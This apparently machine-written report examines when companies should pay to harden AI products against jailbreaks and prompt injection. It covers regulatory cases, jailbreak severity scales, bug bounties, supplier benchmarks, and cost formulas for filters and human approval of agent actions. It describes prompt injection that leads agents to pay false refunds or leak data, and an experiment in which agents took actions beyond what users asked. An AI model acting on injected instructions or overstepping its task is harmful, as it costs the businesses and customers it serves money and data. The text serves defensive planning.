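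Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, mostly because of the government's action, and then rebounded, according to Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. The company told shareholders that its annualised revenue, one month's revenue multiplied by 12, was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July, or about $3.9 billion and $5.4 billion a month. Hammond gives no figure for June. Steady growth would have produced about $4.6 billion that month, so each 5 percent shortfall would equal about $230 million.

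For a developer this large, a few weeks off the market can cost far more than the fines in the state laws on frontier models. Growth recovered. Even so, Anthropic warned in its prospectus for a stock market listing that the government could take similar action again, which could seriously harm its reputation, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

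### Grok had weak safeguards

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X discovered that xAI's chatbot Grok would edit photos of real people, including children, to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. They only had to post a request under somebody's photo, without any jailbreak, and Grok published the result.

Regulators responded within days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general began one on 14 January. On 26 January the European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to find out whether X had properly assessed the risks before adding Grok's features. By that date X had restricted image editing to paying users and then announced that Grok would stop putting real people in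 revealing clothes.

Malaysia ended its 12-day block on 23 January, after X had added safeguards. The controls on Fable 5 also ended after a repair. The formal investigations take much longer. In an earlier case under the same EU law, about other features of X, the Commission took almost two years, from December 2023 to December 2025, to impose a fine of €120 million. A repair made in the first fortnight can't undo the harm under investigation, but it may count in the company's favour at the end of the case.

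Grok's record supports the claim that very weak safeguards prompt regulators to intervene. It is weaker evidence about adversarial robustness, because hardly anyone had to defeat a safeguard. A company that refuses plain requests for such images has already avoided most of what went wrong at X, and the case doesn't show what it would gain by also withstanding cleverer requests.

The EU ban that followed the scandal also affects xAI's competitors, since it applies to every provider of an image generator. The US federal government responded differently. In the same week that Ofcom opened its investigation, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would bring Grok into its networks. Five months later the same administration suspended Fable 5, whose safeguards were far stronger. Officials evidently cared about different harms, and perhaps also about which company was involved.

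### DeepSeek and the data in China

The clearest measured gap in robustness is between DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and its American competitors. In tests CAISI published on 30 September 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American AI to win, and its announcement praised American models, but a biased choice of tests would not easily explain so large a gap.

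Most of the well-known restrictions on DeepSeek came before those tests and rested on other grounds:

- Italy's data protection authority blocked the service on 30 January 2025, after the company gave unsatisfactory answers about what personal data it collected and where it stored them.
- Texas banned the app from state devices the next day, and Australia banned it from government devices on 4 February, citing security risks.
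- South Korea's privacy regulator stopped new downloads on 15 February. They resumed in late April, after DeepSeek had changed its privacy practices.

The governments that acted against DeepSeek in the winter of 2024–25 were mainly worried about data flowing to China. They could also have cited robustness, since the network company Cisco reported on 31 January 2025 that all 50 harmful prompts in its test of DeepSeek's R1 model had succeeded. A far more robust model that sent the same data to the same servers would almost certainly have met the same bans. South Korea's case ended much like the Fable 5 and Malaysian cases, with the restriction lifted after the company fixed the problem that the regulator had named.

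### What OpenAI said about safety

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. Florida has also opened a criminal investigation and, Gold reports, alleges that ChatGPT may have aided the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI rejects Florida's claims.

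These cases depend on the difference between what a company says about its product and how the product behaves. Hardening could reduce that difference by making the product behave more as described. If a teenager can get round a refusal by claiming to be writing a story, a safeguard that detects this false claim makes a statement such as "ChatGPT refuses to help with self-harm" more accurate. Much of the alleged harm didn't involve an attack, though. A chatbot that goes along with a user's delusions over weeks of conversation has a reliability problem that a test with jailbreak prompts would not detect.

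A company can also narrow the gap between its claims and its product's robustness by promising less. This costs almost nothing and is a sensible legal precaution, but it is a poor substitute for safety. A developer that spends heavily on hardening and then advertises its product as "safe" may be in a worse legal position than one that spends less and publishes its attack success rates. Courts have not yet decided whether OpenAI's statements were misleading, so the suits show what state officials chose to challenge but not what penalties might follow.

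### Precautions and fines after data breaches

There is almost no direct evidence in AI for the third possible benefit of hardening, a lower penalty. Conventional cybersecurity has a longer record, including four fines that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, imposed after attacks that exposed personal data. These fines show what the regulator rewards.

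| Company | Year of fine | Sum before reductions | Final fine | Main reasons for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Airways | 2020 | £30 million | £20 million | Quick action and cooperation after the attack (£6 million), the pandemic (£4 million) |
| Marriott | 2020 | £28 million | £18.4 million | Cooperation and repairs (£5.6 million), the pandemic (£4 million) |
| Advanced, a software supplier to the health service | 2025 | £6.09 million | £3.07 million | Work with police and security agencies after the attack, a settlement |
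| Capita, an outsourcing company | 2025 | £45 million | £14 million | Later security improvements, help for the people affected, a settlement |

Nearly all of the credit was for what companies did after the attack. That isn't surprising, because the ICO had fined each of them for poor security beforehand. The 2020 and 2025 sums are also not fully comparable. The £30 million and £28 million are the starting points in the ICO's final decisions, while the figures for Advanced and Capita are proposals that the companies then disputed, so part of those reductions may reflect the ICO changing its mind about the facts. (The ICO had originally proposed fining British Airways £183 million, and most of the fall from there came from a different way of calculating the fine.)

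Earlier precautions matter more in deciding whether a company broke the law at all. In 2019 hackers published data on millions of people stolen from Bulgaria's tax agency, and one of those people sued the agency. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation holding the data has to prove its measures were appropriate. The ruling would apply to the retailer if a prompt injection made its assistant leak customers' addresses. Without a threat model, test results and logs, the retailer would have very little to defend itself with.

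Some American laws give companies credit for taking security precautions. Since 2018 Ohio has given companies a defence against certain data-breach claims if they follow a recognised security framework. Since 2021 the federal health department has had to consider, when setting fines for breaches of health data, whether a company had followed such practices for the previous 12 months. Companies can use these rules to decide what to document, but the rules don't show how much money that documentation has saved anyone.

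Private lawsuits follow a similar pattern to the ICO's fines. Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti (2014), in *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation*, studied which American breaches led to federal lawsuits. The odds of a suit were about six times lower when the company had offered its customers free credit monitoring, a service that warns them of fraud in their name. The odds were 3.5 times higher when people had lost money. Companies that offer monitoring may also be better run or have less serious breaches, so the offer probably explains only part of the difference.

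The ICO could criticise Advanced for failing to use multi-factor authentication everywhere because security professionals agree that companies should. The comparison with AI is loose because there is no equally settled list of precautions against prompt injection. Until there is one, it will be harder for a regulator to call a company careless, or for a careful company to prove that it did enough.

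### Why the record is hard to read

No court or regulator appears to have reduced a company's liability under an AI safe harbour. This is unlikely to have happened in the EU because the rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Texas's defence for companies that find their own violations has existed for less than a year. The state must first give a company 60 days to fix a problem, so the cases where the law works best, in which the company fixes the problem in time, may never become public.

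The public cases are also a skewed sample, because the companies that spend most on robustness tend to have the most dangerous products, and officials watch those companies. Suppose 1,000 companies sell AI products and 100 of them make models that could do serious damage. The table shows what might happen in a year if hardening reduced the risk of intervention for every kind of company.

| Type of company | Number | Regulator acts against | Share |
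|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model, heavily hardened | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Dangerous model, lightly hardened | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Ordinary product, heavily hardened | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Ordinary product, lightly hardened | 800 | 8 | 1% |

In this example, heavy hardening cuts the risk of regulatory action by two thirds for companies selling dangerous models and removes it for those selling ordinary products. Across both groups, however, regulators act against 8 of the 180 heavily hardened companies (4.4 percent) and 14 of the 820 lightly hardened ones (1.7 percent). Someone who compared these totals without considering what each company sold would wrongly conclude that hardening attracts regulators.

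Fable 5 belongs in the first row and Grok's image editor probably in the second, but two cases aren't enough to estimate the percentages. Regulators could supply some of the missing numbers by publishing the cases they closed without action, along with the precautions that persuaded them. A company that wants its case closed this way has to keep its test results from before the attack, because it can't produce them afterwards.

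## How do companies make the decision today?

Studies of people who test AI products for adversarial robustness suggest that many companies haven't decided who should order the tests and pay for them.

### Who decides, and what gets in the way

In 2020 Kumar and colleagues published interviews with 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning, and only six of the organisations were ready to assign staff to building robust models. According to Kakkad and colleagues, most of the engineers and incident responders in those interviews lacked the skills to secure their systems. They also cite a study of 72 practitioners who knew little about security and privacy threats because their work prioritised features.

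For a 2026 paper, Kakkad and colleagues gave 12 professionals a ten-minute online survey. They recruited some of them at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity, so the answers may predate the paper by some time. People with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a machine-learning background alone made no statistically significant difference. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if there were none, was 0.035 for one security question and 0.056 for one machine-learning question. These fall on either side of the usual 0.05 cut-off, but with only 12 people the difference between them means almost nothing. In the academic half of the paper, students poisoned a chatbot's training data as an exercise. This raised their interest in such attacks, but it can't show how companies spend money.

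McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) give more detail about how companies are organised in *Trust and Transparency in AI*. They interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK for an hour each. The interviewees' employers had between 10 and more than 100,000 staff. The table shows how many interviewees raised each problem.

| Problem | People who raised it (of 15) |
|---|---|
| Companies rush to adopt AI without proper risk processes | 13 |
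| Companies rely too much on good faith and assumptions | 11 |
| Nobody has clear responsibility | 10 |
| Departments don't talk to one another | 10 |
| Companies have to take a supplier's compliance on faith | 10 |
| Too few tools exist for assessing AI | 8 |

The researchers found these people through their professional networks and asked about trustworthy AI in general, not only attacks. They didn't interview any machine-learning engineers, who might have described more hardening work than their colleagues knew about. Still, the complaints about responsibility fit what would happen at the retailer. Its finance department loses money to refund fraud, its support team hears from customers whose messages the filter blocked, and its product manager answers for the launch date. Unless one person is in charge of all three problems, each department will argue for a different filter setting. Three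 of the 15 people mentioned an AI council or steering committee, which is one way to settle such arguments.

Knowing about a risk doesn't necessarily make people spend money on it. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews and brainstorming sessions with 25 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's systems for intruders. All 25 had used language models. They recommended safeguards such as running a model on the company's own computers, but few had deployed them. Many were keen to adopt language models anyway, because competitors were doing so. The safeguards were mostly meant to prevent errors and leaks rather than attacks. Still, if security staff adopt AI before the protections they want, a shop's marketing department is unlikely to be more careful.

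Regulation seems to prompt some spending. Seven of the 15 people McCormack and colleagues interviewed thought fines and orders to stop were at least somewhat useful, though five thought fines were too low or ineffective. Fixing a specific, reported flaw is much harder to put off than addressing a general risk, and a company with several reports has to decide which flaw to fix first.

### Ranking a new weakness

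In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. It is for jailbreaks that get past a model's cybersecurity safeguards, and the Forum is taking comments until 21 December. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, describes four scores, each from 0 to 3, that together measure severity and likelihood. Kumari, in *Explained*, gives the question behind each score:

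- **Capability gain:** what can an attacker do with the jailbroken model that they couldn't do before?
- **Capability scope:** how wide a range of tasks does it help with, and how strong is the help?
- **Ease of deployment:** how little effort does it take to put the jailbreak to use?
- **Ease of discovery:** how likely are other people to come across the technique and repeat it?

Suppose a tester privately reports a jailbreak that gets a model to write working attack programs for one common type of web-server flaw. The developer's staff first compare the programs with what attackers can already get from free tools and other companies' models. They decide the jailbreak would save a skilled attacker several days, so they score capability gain at 2. They score scope at 1 because the jailbreak works on only one type of flaw. They score ease of deployment at 2 because an attacker would need a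 few tries and would have to repair the programs. They score ease of discovery at 0 because the tester is a specialist who needed two months to find the jailbreak and has told nobody else.

The table shows how these scores might change later.

| Situation | Gain | Scope | Deployment | Discovery | Sum (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tester reports it privately | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Someone posts it on a forum | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
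| Free tools can now do the same | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

If the developer used only the sum, it would rate the jailbreak as more serious in the last row than in the first, even though the jailbreak no longer gives an attacker anything useful. The framework avoids this by using capability gain to cap the overall rating, which runs from low to critical. A jailbreak that unlocks almost nothing can't rank as critical just because everyone can copy it. Capability gain also sets a minimum rating, so a jailbreak that let a beginner attack a power grid would rank high even if only one person knew about it.

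Anthropic published an earlier draft of such a scale, with similar axes, after its dispute with the US government over Fable 5. In that draft, a zero for capability gain ended the scoring. Otherwise staff added up the four scores to get a level. They could raise that level, for instance if they had no quick fix or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another one, but they could never lower it.

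Anthropic illustrated capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw that month would have been severe, assuming, as Anthropic does for the example, that no other tool could find it. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

### How this differs from scoring software flaws

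Security teams have long ranked ordinary software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each one a number from 0 to 10. The base score depends partly on whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over the internet and how much damage that does to the affected system. It doesn't fall as other tools improve, and Log4Shell, for example, still has a base score of 10.

The two scales also measure harm to different people. A software flaw mainly endangers the people who run the software, while a cyber jailbreak mainly endangers the attacker's targets, who may never have used the model.

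Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks could repeat the mistakes of CVSS, the existing severity scale for software flaws. It cites research showing that companies that choose which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone do no better than choosing at random. A high score is weak evidence that attackers use a flaw, so security teams also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The jailbreak scales estimate likelihood from how easy a technique is to find and use, not from evidence that anyone is using it. Developers could get that evidence from their own logs, but outsiders would have to trust them to report it.

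Resilient Cyber also objects that the same jailbreak can be harmless in a customer-service chatbot and very dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers, yet both cases get the same rating under Anthropic's four criteria. The best reply is that a developer can't know what every customer has connected to its model. It needs a rating to decide what to fix first, and each deployer has to adjust that rating for its own circumstances. Resilient Cyber expects most companies to skip this step, since most skipped it with CVSS. Kumari reports that Microsoft advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data.

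Another objection is that the companies being rated are writing the scale. Capability gain depends on a comparison with other models, which was Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5 in June. By Anthropic's tests, the bypass that Amazon reported would probably score zero. The comparison is still reasonable, because an attacker who can get the same help from a cheaper model gains nothing from the jailbreak, but someone other than the developer should check it. The newsletter Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, to run the scale. OWASP is developing its own scoring system, which also covers data poisoning and agents that misbehave. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project.

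The Forum's scale covers only cyber misuse, so it can't rank a jailbreak that gives help with biological weapons, an assistant that writes obscenities, or an email that tricks the retailer's assistant into paying a refund. The retailer can make its own short ranking based on what an attacker could achieve. Learning where a parcel is would come at the bottom, a false €50 refund in the middle and a copy of the customer address book at the top.

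### Release gates

A release gate is a test that a product has to pass before launch. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how developers of the most capable models use these gates. Each developer defines a dangerous level of cyber ability in advance, and a model that reaches it gets further assessment and extra safeguards. Because the same abilities help people defend computers, developers also have to weigh what defenders would lose under those safeguards.

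A company that sets a release gate early commits to the cost before anyone is under pressure to launch. But the gate's value depends on the quality of its test, and Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that companies still do much of the testing themselves. Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single prompts and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in a long conversation.

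The retailer can write a release condition in one sentence, such as "no refund tool until fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks succeed". To be reasonably confident that the rate is below that limit, it needs to see roughly 3,000 attacks fail in a row, which would happen only about 5 percent of the time if the true rate were 1 in 1,000. For a limit of 1 in 100, it needs about 300. The attacks have to be varied and up to date, since almost any product would withstand one old attack repeated 3,000 times.

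### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders for each valid weakness they report, and someone has to decide what a report is worth. 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for AI models, receives hundreds of submissions a month and ranks them on a scale from 0 to 10. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.30 × share of subjects it works on + 0.30 × average quality of the answers)

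A jailbreak that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, and produces answers of 80 percent quality, scores 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24) = 6.95.

The formula gives higher scores to jailbreaks that work more broadly, but it has no term for how much capability an attacker gains. A jailbreak that made every major model repeat freely available information on every subject tested could score close to 10 with 0DIN. It would rank low on the Frontier Model Forum's scale, because none of the information would be new to an attacker. A company should therefore decide what it is paying for before it copies another organization's price list.

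Anthropic lets researchers submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a programme on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that outside researchers often lack an effective way to report what they find. A company without a reporting channel may first learn of a jailbreak when someone posts it publicly.

### Choosing a supplier and writing the contract

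A deployer can't retrain its supplier's model, as *A2AS* (2025) points out, so it influences the model mainly through its choice of supplier and the terms of their contract.

Buyers got much better public information about suppliers in July 2026, when the non-profit FAR.AI published what it cost to find a universal jailbreak for four leading models. Its testers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques and ran 1,500 combined attacks against each model. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts their cost above $14,200. This shows only that the search failed, and AI Frontiers reports that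 someone did find a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

The retailer cares more about prompt injection, which Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers along with 16 other tests. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers given 15 attempts compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model, 94.3 percent of the time. A gap that large is useful to a buyer even if the exact percentages change in the next version of the test.

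On 1 December Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched an index meant to help people choose a model. The index, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026), combines tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, including under common attacks, with tests of whether it answers harmless ones. A buyer should look at the separate results as well as the combined score, because a model that refuses too much and one that refuses too little could have similar totals.

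Many large companies send suppliers a security questionnaire before they sign. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published one for AI in 2025 that includes questions on model security. A supplier can truthfully answer "yes" when asked whether it tests for attacks without revealing how the tests went. Two thirds of the people McCormack and colleagues interviewed said they had to take suppliers' compliance on faith, which suggests that buyers often have only the supplier's answer to go on. Buyers should ask for the test results, and for how and when the supplier ran the tests.

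The contract can then require the supplier to give 30 days' notice before changing the model, so that the retailer can repeat its tests, and to respond to a reported jailbreak within a set time. The retailer remains responsible for its instructions, its tools and the €50 limit. Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. At €10,000 a month, that would be €120,000, and the retailer would bear the rest of a €2 million loss.

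### Certificates and insurance

Companies can ask an outside auditor to certify them under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate shows that a company has a process for finding and handling risks, but not how often attacks succeed. A draft jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, links test results to the records that the standard calls for and lists the minimum set of documents for auditors.

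Some practitioners doubt certificates are worth much. Three people McCormack and colleagues interviewed said ISO standards were no longer enough and wanted real-time technical checks, and two said auditors face financial pressure to approve their clients. A certificate may still be worth buying if large customers won't sign without one, and the company can count the contracts it would lose.

Insurers put a price on the remaining risk, if they cover it at all. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard generative AI exclusions, written by the data company Verisk, to general liability policies. The exclusions are optional, so two businesses with similar policies may have different cover. Other insurers sell separate cover for AI. Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did in its first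 assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, ties insurance for AI agents to its own standard, which includes adversarial testing.

General liability policies mostly cover injuries, damaged property and harms such as defamation. For a data leak or a series of false refunds, the retailer would probably turn to its cyber or crime policy. It should ask the insurer in writing whether that policy applies when nobody broke into a computer and the assistant followed instructions in a stranger's email.

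If an insurer takes test results into account, the retailer can put a price on part of its robustness. If the premium is €12,000 a year without attack tests and €8,000 with them, the tests save the retailer €4,000 a year in premiums.

### A budget for the retailer

A product manager who wants more robustness has to request money for something specific, such as a test, a bug bounty or an insurance premium. The table shows hypothetical prices for the retailer's assistant.

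| Item | What the retailer pays for | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Release gate | Four rounds of 3,000 attacks at €5,000 each, before launch and after major changes | €20,000 |
| Bug bounty | Ten valid reports at €500 | €5,000 |
| Supplier | A model with better published test results, at €500 more a month | €6,000 |
| Certificate | Nothing, because the retailer sells to consumers who don't ask for one | €0 |
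| Insurance | Premium with test results | €8,000 |
| Total | | €39,000 |

The total is about 11 percent of the €360,000 a year that the retailer expects the assistant to save. If the insurance policy has a €25,000 deductible on each loss, the manager should also keep that much in reserve.

She can adjust each item separately. If the retailer accepts a limit of 1 successful attack in 100, the tests need only a tenth as many attempts. If it removes the refund tool, it can cut the tests further and ask the insurer for a lower premium. The retailer also needs a named person who can switch off the refund tool and pay for an urgent fix from the budget without waiting for the departments to agree, because a serious report may arrive the week after the quarterly test.

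## When is hardening worth its cost?

A hardening budget of €39,000 a year is too high if it prevents €10,000 of losses, and too low if another €5,000 would prevent €50,000 more. To judge its budget, the retailer has to express the costs of hardening and the losses it avoids in the same unit, usually money. Raff and colleagues, who think most companies don't need robust models, made this comparison for models that sort inputs into categories. The same reasoning applies to chatbots and agents.

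### The break-even for a robust classifier

Suppose the retailer uses a model to judge photos of broken lamps. It judges 95 percent of honest photos correctly, and 1 percent of all photos are doctored. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds, while a robust model has the same error rate on attacks as on honest photos. But the robust model makes more mistakes on honest photos than the ordinary model does.

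Out of 10,000 photos, the ordinary model misclassifies 495 of the 9,900 unaltered ones and all 100 doctored ones, for a total of 595 mistakes. A robust model with 94.05 percent accuracy on both kinds of photo also makes 595 mistakes. If every mistake costs the same, the robust model is worth choosing only if its accuracy is less than 0.95 percentage points below the ordinary model's 95 percent accuracy on unaltered photos.

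For the general rule, let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy a robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs c and a successful attack costs r times as much. The robust model correctly judges a share A − z of the attacks, all of which would have fooled the ordinary model, and adds mistakes on a share z of honest inputs. It pays if

p × (A − z) × r × c > (1 − p) × z × c

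When the costs are equal (r = 1), this simplifies to z < A × p, which gives the 0.95 points. Otherwise the largest acceptable loss of accuracy is A × r × p / (1 − p + r × p). The table shows this limit for a model that is 95 percent accurate.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attack costs the same as a mistake | Attack costs 10 times as much | Attack costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
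| 1% | 0.95 points | 8.7 points | 47.7 points |
| 0.1% | 0.095 points | 0.94 points | 8.6 points |
| 0.01% | 0.0095 points | 0.095 points | 0.94 points |

Whether hardening is worth its cost depends mostly on the attack share multiplied by the relative cost of an attack. Raff and colleagues' recommendation against robust models is strongest in the left column, but they accept that equal costs are often unrealistic. For example, if a bank wrongly approves a loan to an honest person, the borrower may repay it voluntarily or the bank may recover the money through the courts, but a fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate.

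Their assumptions about attacks, however, favor the robust model. In experiments they cite, attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most a third of the time. If a third of the doctored photos fool the ordinary model, the acceptable loss in the top left cell falls from 0.95 points to 0.28.

Robust training also costs more. Suppose the robust lamp model costs €30,000 more to train and gives up 0.5 points of accuracy, but overall makes 0.45 fewer mistakes per 100 photos. If each mistake costs €50, the model saves 22.5 cents a photo. The retailer would need about 133,000 photos of broken lamps to recover the extra training cost, which is more than most shops receive.

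Raff and colleagues therefore look for a cheaper fix outside the model. For example, the retailer can ask customers to send the lamp back before it pays a large claim. The researchers examined eight reported attacks and found such a fix for most of them. The clearest exception was an antivirus product whose model attackers fooled by pasting harmless-looking text into malicious files. Anyone could install and study the product, so the company couldn't limit access and had to make the model itself more robust. Raff and colleagues also recommend robust models for governments, banks, and companies whose models go into other companies' software.

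### A chatbot with ten million requests

For a chatbot, whose safeguards stop only some attacks and refuse some harmless requests, hardening pays if

attacks × fall in success rate × loss per success > harmless requests × added false refusal rate × loss per refusal + running cost

In a hypothetical example, a company's chatbot handles 10 million requests a month, nearly all harmless, and uses $200,000 of computing. Each false refusal costs $0.50, the average loss if one refusal in 200 drives away a customer worth $100. The example uses the overhead and refusal rates that Anthropic published for its two generations of filters.

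| Monthly figure | Older filter | Newer filter |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | $47,400 (23.7%) | $2,000 (1%) |
| False refusals | $19,000 (0.38%) | $2,500 (0.05%) |
| Total cost | $66,400 | $4,500 |
| Attempted harm needed to break even | $81,400 | $5,500 |

Attempted harm is the number of attacks multiplied by the loss each would cause if it succeeded. The last row assumes that both filters cut the success rate by 81.6 percentage points, from 86 to 4.4 percent, as the older one did in Anthropic's test. The break-even level of attempted harm is therefore the total cost divided by 0.816. Attempted harm would reach $5,500 with 1,100 attacks that would each cost the company $5, or with a single attack that would cost it $5,500.

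Engineering work thus made filtering worthwhile for a range of companies. A chatbot that faces $30,000 of attempted harm a month should have gone without the older filter but should use the newer one. This result depends on the 81.6-point cut in jailbreak success, which was measured on a fixed collection of jailbreaks. If attackers adapt and the filters cut their success by only 20 points, the break-even rises to $332,000 a month for the older filter and $22,500 for the newer one.

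Some safeguards also make answers worse without refusing anything. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compared defences against jailbreaks and found that simple rule-based ones preserved a model's reasoning far better than ones that make the model reflect on its answers. Defences that call the model several times could become prohibitively expensive. If a safeguard reduced the value of 1 percent of the 10 million answers by an average of five cents each, the loss would be $5,000 a month, more than the newer filter's total cost in the table.

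The company should repeat the calculation for each additional safeguard, using the losses that remain. At $100,000 of attempted harm a month and a 4.4 percent success rate, the remaining loss is $4,400 a month, so another safeguard can be worth at most that much.

### An email agent and the people who approve its actions

Suppose a company's agent reads email and can make payments. If it receives 100 hostile emails a month, 10 percent of them succeed, and each success costs $20,000, the expected loss is $200,000 a month. These figures are also illustrative.

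The company could switch to a hardened model that attackers fool 1 percent of the time, which would cut the loss to $20,000. Or it could keep the old model and have employees approve each of the agent's 50,000 monthly actions at $0.40 each. If the employees stop nine attacks in ten, the loss also falls to $20,000, but the approvals cost another $20,000. The hardened model is the better choice if it adds less than $20,000 a month in costs. Buying both makes little sense, because adding approvals to the hardened model would cost $20,000 and save at most $18,000.

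The weak point is the assumption that people stop nine attacks in ten. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic also tested people on dangerous commands, and they caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 percent, according to a blog post by Hyrax. They caught about 17 percent early in a session and 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier caught 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic benefits when customers let its agent run unattended, but that interest can hardly explain such a wide gap.

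People did better in an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action separately let through about 40 percent of those seven. Nobody was attacking the agent, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal. In the email example, only about one action in 5,000 would be a successful attack, so employees would have far more time to get bored between attacks.

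| How many attacks the approvers stop | Remaining loss | Cost of approvals | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approvals | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| 90% (the assumption) | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| 60% (Yan's participants) | $80,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers) | $172,800 | $20,000 | $192,800 |
| 5% (the same testers after 50 prompts) | $190,000 | $20,000 | $210,000 |

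Having people approve every action is worth the price only if they catch more than 10 percent of attacks. Asking them about fewer actions would cost less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent may act freely, cut permission prompts by 84 percent. With the same reduction, the company would pay $3,200 for 8,000 approvals. But somebody has to configure the sandbox correctly, and fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. Some of Yan's participants wrote their own rules about when the agent should ask. They saw 10.9 prompts instead of 18 but blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted behaviour, mostly because they chose "ask" for nearly everything and then said yes.

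The company can also reduce the loss from each successful attack. If the agent can't pay out more than $500 without a separate check and has access to nothing else of value, ten successful attacks a month cost at most $5,000 instead of $200,000. This is better than both of the other options, unless the company bought the agent to make large payments.

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a company that chooses how widely to use AI and how much to spend on security. Choi assumes that companies give more capable AI more access, so a breach does more damage. The best level of use is θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ), where θ is the AI's ability, μ is how well the company is organised to use it, and λ is how much damage a breach does. If μ = 5 and λ = 4, raising the AI's ability from 1 to 4 lowers the best level of use from 3 to 2. If tighter limits on access cut λ to 1, the same improvement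 raises the best level from 5 to 6. These invented numbers illustrate why restricting an agent's permissions can let a company use it more widely.

### The 37 percent rule

Gordon and Loeb (2002) asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. They calculated the expected loss by multiplying the probability of a breach by the loss it would cause. Spending lowers the probability, but each extra dollar lowers it by less. The company should stop when another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss.

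Suppose the email company's expected loss of $200,000 falls to $200,000 / (1 + spending / $10,000).

| Monthly spending | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $10,000 | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| $20,000 | $66,700 | $86,700 |
| $30,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| $40,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| $50,000 | $33,300 | $83,300 |

The fourth $10,000 spent on hardening saves exactly $10,000, so it only breaks even. The best amount to spend is about $34,700, or 17 percent of the original expected loss. A company that spends this much can still expect to lose about $44,700 a month.

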